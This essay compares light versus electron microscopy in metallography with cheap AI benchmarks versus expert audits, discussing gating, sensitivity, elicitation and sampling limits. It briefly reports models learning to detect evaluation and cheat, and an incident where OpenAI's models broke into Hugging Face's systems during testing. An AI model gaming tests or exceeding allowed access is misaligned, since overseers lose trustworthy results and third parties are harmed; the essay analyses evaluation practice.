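# Should a cheap first test decide which AI models get a costly audit? A comparison with light and electron microscopy in metallography

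## What is being compared, and what does it mean for one test to gate another?

Metallography is the study of the structure of metals and alloys, mostly under a microscope, and of how that structure affects strength and other properties. Metallographers usually start with a light microscope, which is faster and cheaper to use than an electron microscope. Companies that build large AI models work in a roughly similar way. Before a release they run automated tests that take days, and for some models they also bring in experts for work that can take weeks. In both fields, somebody has to decide how much weight to give the result of the cheaper test, and in particular whether a clean result is reason enough to skip the more expensive examination.

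### The two practices

To prepare a metallographic specimen, a technician cuts a small piece of metal from a larger part, usually sets it in resin, grinds and polishes it flat, and etches it with a chemical that attacks some parts of the structure faster than others. Under a light microscope, the etched face of an ordinary steel shows grains of ferrite (nearly pure iron) and patches of pearlite (thin alternating layers of iron and iron carbide). In the 2004 article *Guidance for Choosing When to Use Electron and/or Light Microscopy*, Nester recommends light microscopy for measuring how much of the steel is pearlite or how large the ferrite grains are, because it is easier and quicker. To measure the spacing between the layers in pearlite, Nester uses a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which scans the surface with a beam of electrons. Electrons have a much shorter wavelength than light,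 so the SEM can resolve smaller gaps. It also keeps both the high and low points of a rough surface in focus, and with an X-ray detector it can identify the chemical elements in a particle. Light microscopy has advantages besides price, mainly that it shows a larger area of the specimen at once.

AI testing has more steps between the cheap and costly tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes the main ones. The cheapest is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that software runs and grades. Some automated tests give the model tools and a longer task, such as breaking into a practice computer system to find a hidden "flag". In expert red teaming, specialists work with the model directly and try to get dangerous help from it or get past its safeguards. Human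 uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, since they do not mirror real use. But red teaming covers a narrower set of areas, and the institute's testers usually try each scenario only once, so here too the more detailed test covers less.

Most big releases now get a mixture of internal and outside tests. For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic reported five evaluations of cyberattack skills alongside outside tests by the AI Security Institute on a simulated network. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it both the final model and a "railfree" version, and let it read the raw chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. METR worked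 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises this as too late to catch problems that arise during development. The newest arrangement puts the testers inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four groups.

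### Terms for what a test catches and misses

A *screen* is a cheap, quick test given to every item, whether a steel specimen or an AI model. A *deep audit* is a slow, costly examination, such as a session at the scanning electron microscope (SEM), expert red teaming, a controlled human trial, or a study of a model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit more narrowly, as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims and an evaluation of its systems and practices, both based on deep access to non-public information. Here, a developer's own experts can also carry out a deep audit.

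Suppose that 100 items come in, that 10 of them are faulty, and that the screen sorts them as follows. The numbers are imaginary.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen flags the item | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Screen passes the item | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all items that are faulty, here 10 of 100, or 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty items that the screen flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The other two faulty items are *misses*, or false negatives. *Specificity* is the share of sound items that the screen passes, here 81 of 90, or 90%.

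The chance that a flagged item is faulty depends on the screen's sensitivity and specificity and on prevalence, the share of all items that are faulty. In the table, 8 of the 17 flagged items are faulty. If only 1 item in 100 were faulty, the same screen would flag an average of about 10 sound items and 0.8 faulty ones in every 100, so only about one flag in thirteen would be correct.

In steel, the fault might be an inclusion, a particle of foreign material such as an oxide, that is large enough to start a crack. In an AI model, it might be a tendency to deceive users, but very often it is simply an ability. Developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards are necessary. A model above such a threshold counts as faulty here even if it works exactly as its makers hoped. On a test of such an ability, a high score is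 therefore the bad result, and a miss is a low score from a model that could have done better.

That can happen because the testers did not try hard enough. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, extra tools, further training (fine-tuning) or longer runs. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker could. It can also happen through *test recognition*, when a model detects that it is being tested and perhaps behaves differently as a result. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when someone is evaluating them. Poor elicitation is a little like bad polishing, which can hide a crack in steel, but metallography has no equivalent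 of test recognition.

### Gating and targeting

A screen's result can be used in two ways. In *gating*, it determines whether an item gets a deep audit at all. In *targeting*, the audit happens anyway, and the result determines which parts of the item it covers.

The AI Security Institute's pilot scheme for testing models used quick, mostly automated tests as a gate. Concerning or surprising results triggered more intensive tests, which implies that a model with unremarkable results received only the quick ones.

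One of Nester's steel specimens illustrates targeting. A light micrograph of a sheet in cross-section showed foreign material trapped in the metal. An experienced observer could start to guess what the material was, but to be certain, Nester used X-ray analysis to identify the elements in it. The light image showed where to point the beam. Whether it was used only for targeting depends on what the laboratory would have done with a specimen that looked clean. If the laboratory would not have sent that specimen to the SEM, the light image also served as a gate.

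Both jobs occur in both fields. A metallographer measuring grain size doesn't need the SEM if the light microscope gives a good answer. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes practice among the large developers that belong to it. It reports that developers typically skip these assessments for models well below the frontier, while for stronger models the earlier results can help focus the later work.

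Gating and targeting differ in how they treat the two misses in the table. Under gating, only the 17 flagged items get an audit. Both misses are among the other 83, so the procedure finds at most 8 of the 10 faulty items, however good the audit is. Under targeting, all 100 items get an audit, so the auditors can still find a fault that the screen missed.

Gating and targeting may well find different numbers of faults. If the screen flags 8 of 10 faulty items, and auditors find nine in ten faults where it has pointed them to the right spot but only half where it has given them no lead, gating finds about 7 of the 10 (0.9 × 8 = 7.2) and targeting about 8 (7.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 8.2). Targeting needs nearly six times as many audits to find that one extra fault. This would be absurd for a cosmetic flaw in sheet steel, but might be well worthwhile for a model that could help somebody make a pathogen.

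Gating also leaves some of the screen's errors undetected. A laboratory that audits only the flagged items learns how many flags were false alarms, but not how many faulty items the screen passed. If it estimates the screen's sensitivity from the audited items alone, the estimate will be too high. Statisticians call this *verification bias*. A team that audits everything avoids this problem, except where the audit itself misses faults.

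Still, targeting can unintentionally become gating. Suppose auditors have three days with a new model and spend all three on cyberattack skills because its benchmark scores jumped in that area. A dangerous skill in biology would then go unexamined, just as if the model had never been audited. The same problem can arise within a single subject. The AI Security Institute found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one was not enough to judge how much a model might help in another.

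The question about AI models therefore has two parts: whether a screen can safely decide which of them get a deep audit, and what it regularly misses. The second part matters because a single sensitivity figure doesn't show which items the screen misses. If the misses are more or less random, a second cheap test will catch many of them. If they are concentrated in one kind of model, such as one that shows its capabilities only after long elicitation, the second cheap test will probably miss them too, and an 80% sensitivity measured on easier cases won't predict how many of these models the screen catches. The AI Security Institute listed a version of this among its open scientific questions: how far the results of a lighter set of tests can stand in for those of a heavier one, and where they fail to, for example through false negatives.

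### Why cost forces the question

If deep audits were cheap, developers could audit every model and use the screen only to target the audits. Public prices are rare, and one of the few comes from an investigation after an incident rather than a pre-release audit. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's inquiry used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid credit for using a model), which OpenAI supplied free. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading. The work took six days instead of the planned two. The $400,000 covers the use of the model but not the investigators' time. An audit of a new model might cost much more or much less.

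Trials with human participants mainly take time. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work that goes into making a virus. They ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks with 153 participants, or up to 156 hours in the laboratory per person. Participants could choose among the leading models of the time, so the trial did not delay any one release. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that such studies are feasible for every model and suggests running them periodically instead, to estimate the risk from AI models in general.

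Testers often get little time with a model. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days instead of weeks, and that they shared a single rate-limited connection with other testers and quickly ran into its limits. The blogger miclchen collected published testing times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model and spot-checking the results, so individual entries may be wrong. The post lists three weeks for METR's work on GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and three working days for the AI Security Institute's work on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the post also quotes, gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

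Screens cost money as well. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one automated comparison of 9 models on 9 benchmarks at about $40,000, or roughly $500 for each model on each benchmark. That is small next to $400,000, but a single run of one demanding benchmark on a leading model can cost $2,829. Building a hard test can cost far more than running it. Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy such vulnerabilities on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

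## How do metallographers decide when to use an electron microscope?

A light microscope is quick to use once a specimen is ready, but preparing the specimen takes longer, sometimes a whole day. The technician's choices during preparation limit what either kind of microscope can show.

### Preparing the specimen

Metallographers first have to decide where to cut the specimen. The *Standard Guide for Preparation of Metallographic Specimens* (2017), known as E3 and published by the American standards body ASTM, bases this choice on the purpose of the study. For routine work, it recommends the places where the material probably varies most. In a casting, these might be a zone where the alloying elements have separated strongly and another where they have hardly separated. In a coil of wire, they could be the two ends. If a part has failed, the specimen should come from as close to the break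 as possible, often with another from a sound area for comparison.

What a sample shows also depends on the direction of the cut. A cut across a rolled bar shows how impurities vary from the centre to the surface and how deep any corrosion goes. A cut along the bar is better for judging how many inclusions the steel contains and how far rolling has stretched its grains. For this reason, DoITPoMS's *Sample Preparation*, a teaching page from the University of Cambridge, recommends mounting pieces in more than one orientation.

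All this happens before anyone looks through a microscope. If the flaw is in a part of the bar that nobody sampled, neither a light microscope nor an electron microscope will show it. ASTM notes that people easily take too few specimens and seldom study too many.

The piece is usually 12 to 25 mm across. Sawing is easy and generates fairly little heat, but it leaves a rough face with a layer of deformed metal. An abrasive wheel is faster and cuts more smoothly, though the wrong blade or too little coolant can alter the structure that the metallographer wants to see. The technician then sets the piece in plastic, using either a hot press or a resin that hardens by itself. Fast acrylic resins harden in about ten minutes, while some epoxies need up to 20 hours. The technician then grinds the piece on finer and finer abrasives, each of which removes the damage from the one before, and polishes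 it with loose abrasive particles of 6 micrometres or less. How fine the polish must be depends on what the metallographer wants to learn. According to ASTM, a rough polish is often good enough for measuring grain size or hardness.

Poor specimen preparation can produce a convincing false result. The ASM Handbook article *Metallography* (2004) gives an example from steel. Some early investigators reported a structure they called sorbite or troostite-sorbite. The metallographer Jose Ramon Vilella realised that structures like this could come from a layer of distorted metal left by the early stages of preparation. When he alternately polished and etched a specimen until the layer was gone, the same spot showed ordinary pearlite. A more powerful microscope probably wouldn't have helped the early investigators much, because the false structure was physically present on the surface.

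### Looking, from low magnification to high

Metallographers usually examine the polished face before and after etching it. Risktec (2022), an engineering consultancy, describes this as the usual practice for sections through failed parts. Etching brings out the grains but can hide other features. The ASM Handbook gives the example of a copper ingot with spider-shaped cracks at its centre. The cracks showed clearly when the polished metal drew in a fluorescent dye, but etching can make them hard to see.

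Etching is also easy to overdo. Under laboratory instructions from the University of Cambridge, students etch in stages, starting lightly and checking the result under the microscope. If the surface is burnt or corroded, Ahuir-Torres (2023), in *Microscopy Techniques to Analyse the Characteristics of the Metallic Materials*, recommends polishing and etching it again. Metallographers therefore use the light microscope to check that a specimen is fit to examine before they use it to help decide whether electron microscopy is needed.

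Metallographers then raise the magnification in steps, and the area in view shrinks quickly. The ASM Handbook gives figures for typical lenses. At 100 times, the view is a circle of metal about 1 mm across, with a depth of about 20 micrometres in focus. At 1,000 times, near the top of the light microscope's useful range, the circle is 0.1 mm across, with a hundredth of the area, and the depth in focus is only about 0.1 micrometres.

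An SEM can magnify much more, up to about 100,000 times. At 10,000 times, an image of the same size would cover a patch 0.01 mm across, and covering a specimen 12 mm square would take more than a million images. An operator can't search the whole specimen by hand at that magnification, so they have to know roughly where to look. The SEM can help them find the area because it also works at low magnification. But below about 500 times, according to the ASM Handbook, its contrast is sometimes too poor to show a structure that is obvious in a basic light microscope.

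### Does light always come first?

The ASM Handbook calls the light microscope "still the first and most important examination device" in metallography, with the examination moving on to an electron microscope "if necessary". A light microscope can show grain size and the size, shape and distribution of many particles. An electron microscope might be needed for very small particles or for dislocations, which are line-shaped defects in the arrangement of the atoms.

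A stricter rule appears in a chapter reposted online, apparently the metallography chapter of the *Smithells Metals Reference Book*, edited by Gale and Totemeier (2003). According to the chapter, light microscopy should always come first, and it may show both that electron microscopy is necessary and where to apply it. A single examination may therefore serve for both gating and targeting.

Nester, who worked in research at a steel company, instead advises choosing a microscope based on what the project requires. If it needs finer resolution, more depth of field or information about chemistry, the SEM is the right tool. Otherwise, a light microscope is often enough, and Nester complains that technical publications sometimes print SEM images of structures that a simple light micrograph would have shown. Nester calls the two instruments complementary, as does Ahuir-Torres, and does not require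 using one before the other.

In Nester's examples, the metallographer knows from the question alone which instrument to use. To measure how much of a steel is pearlite, they can use a standard method called a point count, in which they lay a grid of points over the image and calculate the share that fall on pearlite. This also works on electron images, so light is only the more convenient choice. To measure the spacing between pearlite's layers, they need the SEM from the start, whether or not the specimen looks suspicious under light.

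In another example, the specimen came from the nozzle of a tundish, the vessel that feeds molten steel into a casting mould, and contained many particles of alumina, an oxide of aluminium. A light microscope with image-analysis software can measure the size and distribution of the particles on the polished face, without the SEM. But a flat cut through a cluster of particles doesn't show its shape, so Nester's laboratory put the specimen in a 3% bromine solution for several minutes. The bromine dissolved the surrounding steel and left the clusters standing free, and the SEM could then keep a whole cluster in focus from top to bottom.

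In this case, the SEM was worth using even if the light image showed nothing alarming, because the two instruments gave different information about the same particles. Light microscopy still had to come first on that piece of metal, since once the bromine had dissolved the steel, there was no flat polished face left to measure.

Of the examples, only Nester's steel sheet with the trapped foreign material fits the handbook rule well, because the light image itself showed that the SEM was needed.

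Ordinary inspection can still work as a gate, even if nobody thinks of it as one. ASTM lists checking metal against a specification as a major use of metallography. If a buyer's specification sets a limit on grain size and the steel meets it, the laboratory has no reason to go further. The steel might have some other fault that only an SEM would show, but nobody has asked about it. A metallographer can therefore read the light image perfectly and the laboratory can still miss a fault, because the customer's question was too narrow. (Some faults are also too small for light to show at all, which is a separate problem.)

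Inclusions are a partial exception. Nester's list of ASTM standards includes methods for rating them with a light microscope and one for rating them with an SEM, so a laboratory that cares about inclusions can start with the SEM.

### When a part has broken

The usual order changes when the item is a broken part. ASTM asks the investigator to finish studying the fracture surface, or at least document it, before anyone takes a metallographic specimen. *Scanning Electron Microscopy in Failure Analysis*, from the commercial testing company Infinita Lab, describes a full sequence. The investigator first examines the part with the naked eye and low-power optical equipment to mark regions of interest. Next, the investigator uses the SEM at low magnification to find where the crack began and which way it spread, and then at high magnification to work out how the metal failed. X-ray analysis then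 identifies the elements in any particles or corrosion at the origin. The laboratory cuts a cross-section last, to study the metal's internal structure.

Panzenböck (2018), in *Scanning Electron Microscope, an Essential Equipment for Failure Analysis*, puts the SEM just as early, normally as the second step, after the naked eye has given first results such as whether the fracture is brittle or ductile. Neidel, Cagliyan and colleagues (2018), of Siemens' gas turbine works in Berlin, describe in *The Failure Analysts' Mightiest Tool* how they photograph larger features through low-power light microscopes. They credit the SEM with revolutionising the study of finer features.

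So light microscopy still comes first here, but only at low power. Light microscopy that needs a cut, polished and etched section moves to the end, mostly because fractures are rough. At 1,000 times magnification, a light microscope keeps only about a tenth of a micrometre in focus, and a broken surface is far rougher than that. According to the ASM Handbook, the SEM has a depth of focus of about 2 mm at 10 times magnification and still about 1 micrometre at 10,000 times, so it can examine the fracture as it is. McGraw Hill's *Techniques of Failure Analysis* (2008), a supplement to an engineering textbook, likewise says that the SEM examines the actual fracture surface, while metallography with the optical microscope requires cutting out a piece.

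Cutting out that piece can destroy evidence. Neidel and colleagues compare the fracture surface to data storage for everything that happened to the part before and during the failure. Panzenböck's examples give an idea of what it may contain:

- Fine parallel lines called striations show that repeated loading broke the part.
- Small pits called dimples show that the metal stretched before it tore, and their shape indicates the direction of the load.
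- Tree-like crystals called dendrites show that the metal did not solidify properly during casting or welding.

In another of Panzenböck's cases, a crack in stainless steel had started at a non-metallic inclusion. The inclusion appeared dark in one type of SEM image, and X-ray analysis could identify it. A saw cut in the wrong place might have removed the inclusion. Investigators handle fractures carefully even before they reach the laboratory. McGraw Hill warns against touching the broken surfaces or trying to fit them back together, and Risktec recommends bubble wrap for transport because it sheds no fibres.

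In this sort of work, a laboratory that already has both microscopes may well get its first useful answer sooner from the SEM, although the light microscope costs less to buy. A fracture can go into the SEM without mounting, grinding or polishing, whereas a section for the light microscope needs all three. Panzenböck says that customers want a quick and efficient explanation, and presents the SEM as the normal way to confirm what the eye suggests.

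This order of work has limits, because some parts are too big for an SEM. In 2008, McGraw Hill gave the size of a typical SEM chamber as 1 by 2 by 5 inches. A broken crankshaft would not fit, so someone would have to cut off the broken end first. That may be one reason ASTM accepts documentation as a minimum. For such cuts, Warren Forensics' *Fracture Surface Protection* (2013) advises photographing the component in its original position, recording where the cuts will go, and keeping heat away from the break. It recommends a cutting torch only as a last resort, and no closer than six inches to the break.

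Some fractures give the investigator little information. Neidel and colleagues note that when tool steel breaks from a simple overload, the surface can be completely featureless. If a part has cracked without breaking in two, they force the crack open to expose a surface they can examine. ZEISS, which makes both kinds of microscope, says that the order and extent of the steps vary from case to case.

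For failure analysis, the ASM Handbook advises starting at low magnification and working upward. It calls cutting up the part immediately a common mistake. This advice is compatible with using the SEM early, provided someone has looked over the whole part first. It is harder to reconcile with a rule that metallographers must always examine a polished section under a light microscope before using an electron microscope.

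A cheap first test of an AI model usually doesn't use up the evidence needed for an expensive one, because testers can run the second test on another copy of the same model.

### How much of this is gating?

In failure analysis, the first look is almost entirely for targeting. The part has broken, so everyone already knows that something went wrong, even if the cause turns out to be misuse and not the metal. In the terms of the table in the previous section, prevalence is close to 100%, so a screen that sorts sound items from faulty ones would be no use. The investigator needs the first look to show where to examine the part more closely. *Failure Analysis*, from the engineering consultancy Structural Integrity Associates, comes close to saying this when it says that the visual examination determines how many specimens to remove and from where. METR's inquiry after OpenAI's models broke into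 Hugging Face was in a similar position, since nobody needed a benchmark to know there was something to investigate.

Routine work involves more gating. A laboratory that checks grain size or pearlite content will normally stop at the light microscope if the result is acceptable, and most specimens of this kind are probably never examined in an SEM. The handbook rule's "if necessary" also implies that some specimens need only the light microscope. But the choice of instrument often doesn't depend on the light image. In Nester's pearlite and alumina examples, the metallographer can choose before seeing any image, knowing only what the customer wants to find out. The choice depends on the light image only when the image shows something unexpected, as it did with the steel sheet.

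So it is only partly right that metallographers use light microscopy as a cheap gate before electron microscopy, and the part that is right supports gating AI models less than it might seem to. When the question is grain size, the light microscope directly measures what the customer wants to know, and the SEM would add little. A developer who lets a benchmark score decide whether a model gets an expert audit takes a greater risk, because the score is usually only indirect evidence of what the developer is worried about, such as how much the model would help a real attacker.

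## What does the light microscope miss?

A light microscope can miss a fault in two ways. In an *instrument miss*, the fault is in the section being examined, but light cannot show it. In a *sampling miss*, the fault is in metal that nobody looked at. Examining more sections with the same microscope reduces sampling misses but not instrument misses. Those require a better microscope, which still can't show a fault in metal that nobody has cut open.

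### Too fine for light

A lens turns each point of the specimen into a small blurred disc. If two points are very close together, their discs merge. The smallest distance at which a microscope still shows two points as separate is about

d = λ / (2·NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. (NA is the sine of half the cone's angle, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the specimen.) PACE's *Microstructural Analysis*, a guide from a supplier of metallographic equipment, gives the wavelength of green light as 0.54 micrometres (µm). A good lens working in air has an NA of about 0.95, so d is 0.54 / 1.9, or about 0.28 µm. With a drop of oil between lens and specimen, NA can reach about 1.4 and d falls to about 0.19 µm. There is little left to gain after that, because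 a sine can't exceed 1 and the refractive index of the oil is only about 1.5.

Beyond a certain magnification, the picture gets bigger but shows no new detail. As a rule of thumb, PACE puts the highest useful magnification at 1,000 times the NA, so a lens with an NA of 0.65 is useful up to about 650 times. Schnarr and Kern (2019), in *Metallic Grain Structures and Their Microscopic Analysis*, set the practical size limit above the resolution limit, at about 1 µm, and leave anything smaller to electron microscopes. This is probably because recognising a structure takes more than telling two points apart.

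Duplex stainless steel, a mixture of ferrite and austenite grains, can become dangerously brittle through changes below this limit. Sakata, Seshimo and colleagues (2018), in *In Service Embrittlement of 25% Cr Super Duplex Stainless Steel*, investigated a vessel that had accidentally run above 300–350 °C for at least six months and then broken in a brittle way. Its microstructure looked normal, with the right balance of ferrite and austenite and no visible intermetallic compounds, which can make such steel brittle. But in Charpy tests, which measure how much energy a notched bar absorbs when a swinging hammer breaks it, both the plate and the weld absorbed very little. The investigators concluded that the steel had suffered "475 °C embrittlement", a loss of toughness that sets in around that temperature.

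In *748 K (475 °C) Embrittlement of Duplex Stainless Steel*, Örnek, Burke and colleagues heated a similar steel to 475 °C. The ferrite separated into chromium-rich and iron-rich regions, and many precipitates formed, between 0.05 and 0.4 µm across. Much of that range is below the 0.28 µm limit for a lens in air. *475°C Embrittlement of Duplex Stainless Steel* reports that the ferrite had already separated after five hours. That study used both scanning electron microscopes and transmission electron microscopes, which send the beam through a very thin slice of metal.

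In the case of the broken vessel, though, the hammer test revealed the problem. When one cheap test misses something, sometimes another fairly cheap test that works on a different principle can find it without an expensive one.

### Depth, composition and crystal orientation

Features large enough to see with a light microscope can still be misleading. In the light micrograph of Nester's tundish nozzle specimen, the alumina looked like separate particles in the steel. The SEM image taken after the bromine treatment showed that these particles were part of a connected three-dimensional network. An SEM image of the flat polished face would presumably have shown separate particles too, so revealing the network depended as much on the bromine treatment as on the SEM.

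A more serious weakness is that the light microscope doesn't show composition, so metallographers have to infer what an inclusion is made of from its shape and shade of grey. Under ASTM's E45 standard, as PACE describes it, light grey streaks count as sulphides, black streaks as silicates, rows of small particles as alumina, and isolated round particles as globular oxides.

Bag, Konar and colleagues (2024), in *Development of an Improved Inclusion Assessment Approach for Steels*, checked how well this works on steel pipe for oil wells. They cut each specimen in half, ran automated light microscopy on one half, and ran an automated SEM with X-ray analysis on the other. Light microscopy put 76% of the inclusions in the globular class and identified 22% as sulphides. X-ray analysis identified about 79% as titanium carbonitrides, which have no class in the light-microscope standard. Globular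 oxides made up 9% and sulphides of all shapes about 4%. The SEM also counted three times as many inclusions over the same area. Some of that gap might come from the counting rules, since E45 ignores inclusions less than 2 µm wide.

So the light microscope had shown many of these particles, but the software had misclassified them. Bag and colleagues point out that a steelmaker who relied on the light results would try to change how the plant removes oxygen or sulphur from the steel, which might do nothing about titanium particles. A screen can detect something real and still lead to the wrong follow-up work.

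Crystal orientation is the direction in which the rows of atoms in a grain point. Polarised light partly reveals it in metals such as titanium, zirconium and magnesium, whose crystals rotate the light, so that differently oriented grains look brighter or darker. Cubic crystals, including ferrite and austenite, don't do this. Aluminium is cubic too, but Schnarr and Kern describe a way round this, an electrolytic etch that grows an oxide layer whose thickness depends on each grain's orientation. Even then, a difference in brightness shows that two grains point in different directions but doesn't directly give the angle between them. To measure orientations, metallographers normally use an SEM with a detector for electron backscatter diffraction, which records the pattern a crystal makes when it scatters electrons.

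### The metal that nobody looked at

For many uses of steel, the largest inclusion matters more than the average one. According to *Developing ASTM E 2283* (2007), many bearing failures have started at large, hard inclusions. But the largest inclusion in a part is very unlikely to be on the polished face.

If a block of steel 12 mm thick contains one inclusion 50 µm across, a flat cut at a random depth has about a 1 in 240 chance (0.05 / 12) of hitting it, because the cut must pass within 25 µm of the inclusion's centre. A cut that hits the inclusion will usually pass to one side of the centre, so a spherical inclusion will look on average only about 79% as wide as it is.

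Averages don't have this problem. PACE explains that inclusions occupy the same share of a section's area as of the metal's volume, as long as the metallographer measures enough fields. A laboratory can therefore have a good estimate of the total amount of inclusions in a steel but little idea how big the largest one is.

An electron microscope doesn't solve this by itself. A 50 µm inclusion is nearly 180 times as wide as the finest detail that light can resolve in air, so a light microscope would easily show one on the polished face. The SEM's extra resolution doesn't help find it, and at high magnification the SEM covers much less area in the same time. Automation narrows this gap. Bag and colleagues' SEM covered about 150 mm² on most specimens, nearly as much as their light microscope, but that is still a fingernail-sized patch of a whole pipe.

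The patch's location also matters. Cockings, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Inclusion analysis in a dual-phase automotive strip steel*, took samples at ten positions across a metre of steel strip and estimated the size of the largest inclusion at each, using the statistical method described below. The estimate was about 41 µm near the middle and about 5 and 11 µm at the two edges. A laboratory that sampled only an edge would have judged the steel much cleaner than it was.

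### Estimating the largest inclusion from small samples

Metallographers can't polish their way through a whole part, but they can estimate what they would find if they did. Murakami (1994), in *Inclusion Rating by Statistics of Extreme Values*, sets out the procedure, which ASTM later standardised in a somewhat different form as E2283:

1. Choose a standard inspection area and examine many areas of that size.
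2. In each area, find the largest inclusion and record its size. Murakami uses the square root of its area on the section.
3. Rank these sizes from smallest to largest, and give the j-th of n sizes the value y = −ln(−ln(j/(n + 1))).
4. Plot the sizes against y and draw a straight line through the points.

If the points lie close to the line, the sizes follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for the largest value in each of many samples. The probability that the largest inclusion in one area is no bigger than x is then exp(−exp(−(x − λ)/δ)). Here λ is the location, the size at which the line crosses y = 0 (not wavelength, as before), and δ is the scale, the slope of the line.

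To extrapolate to a volume T times larger than the one inspected in a single area, the metallographer looks for the size that only one area in T would exceed on average. This is

x = λ + δ·y, with y = −ln(−ln(1 − 1/T)).

Suppose the fit gives λ = 20 μm and δ = 4 μm, and T = 1,000. Then y is 6.91, and x is 20 + 4 × 6.91, or about 48 μm. The largest inclusion in a typical single area would be only about 22 μm.

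| T | y | Estimated largest inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 29 µm |
| 100 | 4.60 | 38 µm |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 48 µm |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 57 µm |

Each tenfold increase in volume adds about 9 µm, but these volumes are small. Cockings and colleagues convert an inspected area into a volume by multiplying it by the average of the recorded largest sizes. For areas of 150 mm² and an average of 22 µm, the volume is about 3.3 mm³, so T = 1,000 corresponds to a cube of steel with sides of only about 15 mm.

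The 48 µm figure is closer to a mid-range estimate than an upper limit. Even if the Gumbel curve is exactly right, the largest inclusion in the bigger volume has a 63% chance of exceeding 48 µm. For a limit that the largest inclusion has a 95% chance of staying below, an engineer would need about 60 µm.

For hard steels, Murakami also gives a formula that links this size to the fatigue limit, the highest stress that the metal can bear over and over without breaking. The limit falls with the sixth root of the inclusion's size. An inclusion of 48 µm instead of 22 µm would therefore lower it by about 12%. (In softer steels, with a Vickers hardness below 400, he found that the inclusions in ordinary commercial steel did no harm to the fatigue limit.)

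Murakami tested the approach on tool steel. From the inclusions at which 34 test pieces had broken, he predicted that the largest inclusion in 100 pieces would be about 138 µm, and used this size to predict the lowest fatigue strength to expect. The prediction agreed well with the experiments. But the inclusion sizes came from broken test pieces, which show the inclusion that caused the fracture, rather than from the polished sections he proposed as a substitute because fatigue tests take so long. The result is therefore better evidence for the statistics than for the quicker way of collecting the data.

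### What the estimate takes for granted

The method assumes that the curve keeps its shape well beyond the data. Murakami says it isn't obvious in advance how closely inclusions in real steels follow extreme-value statistics, though he had found many that did. A Gumbel line also rises without limit, by the same amount for each tenfold increase in volume. Shi, Atkinson and colleagues (2002) preferred the generalised Pareto distribution, which they fitted to inclusions above a chosen size. This curve can level off towards a maximum, so the two methods can give quite different answers for a large volume even when both fit the sample.

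The inspected areas also have to represent the rest of the metal, and in the steel strip they were far from representative. One fit may also mix several kinds of defect, each with its own distribution. Cetin, Roiko and Mina (2014), in *Towards proper sampling and statistical analysis of defects*, treat this as one of the main issues, along with going from a flat section to a volume. Separating the kinds helps only if the microscope can distinguish them. When Bag and colleagues extrapolated for alumina alone, the largest inclusion estimated from the SEM data was 75–90% smaller than the one estimated from the light microscope data, mainly because the light method had misclassified long inclusions of other kinds as alumina.

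ASTM's *Standard Practice for Extreme Value Analysis of Nonmetallic Inclusions in Steel* (2019) restricts the method to indigenous inclusions, which form in the steel through chemical reactions. It excludes exogenous ones, such as bits of furnace lining or slag, because nobody can predict their distribution. ASTM calls for complete inspection to find those, for example with ultrasound. The foreign material that Nester found in the steel sheet was exogenous, so a metallographer could not have used this method to predict it from clean sections elsewhere in the sheet, however many they examined.

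Extreme-value analysis therefore helps with sampling misses, for one kind of defect at a time, but not with instrument misses, because its only input is a list of sizes and a defect that the microscope doesn't show is never listed. Extreme-value forecasts for language models are limited in the same way, since they can only extend a measurement that somebody has already chosen to make. A metallographer could have polished 24 sections of the duplex steel vessel, recorded the largest inclusion in each, and correctly predicted the largest in the whole wall, but the estimate would not have indicated that the ferrite had become brittle.

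## How are AI models tested in tiers before release?

A metallographer can often tell from the customer's question which microscope to use. An AI developer has to decide how thoroughly to test a model that hardly anyone has used yet. It usually decides from cheaper evidence, such as benchmark scores or how far the model seems to have advanced beyond the last one that experts studied closely. Several large developers have published rules for this decision, which differ most in what happens to a model that looks unremarkable on the cheaper evidence.

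### From benchmarks to simulated attacks

In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described three common kinds of assessment. The cheapest is a *relative capability assessment*, in which a developer compares a new model with one it has already evaluated, mostly on automated benchmarks. The biology benchmarks included LAB-Bench, a set of practical research tasks, and WMDP, a set of questions on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or computer attacks. Developers may run only part of a benchmark at first, then the rest if the early scores approach an area of concern.

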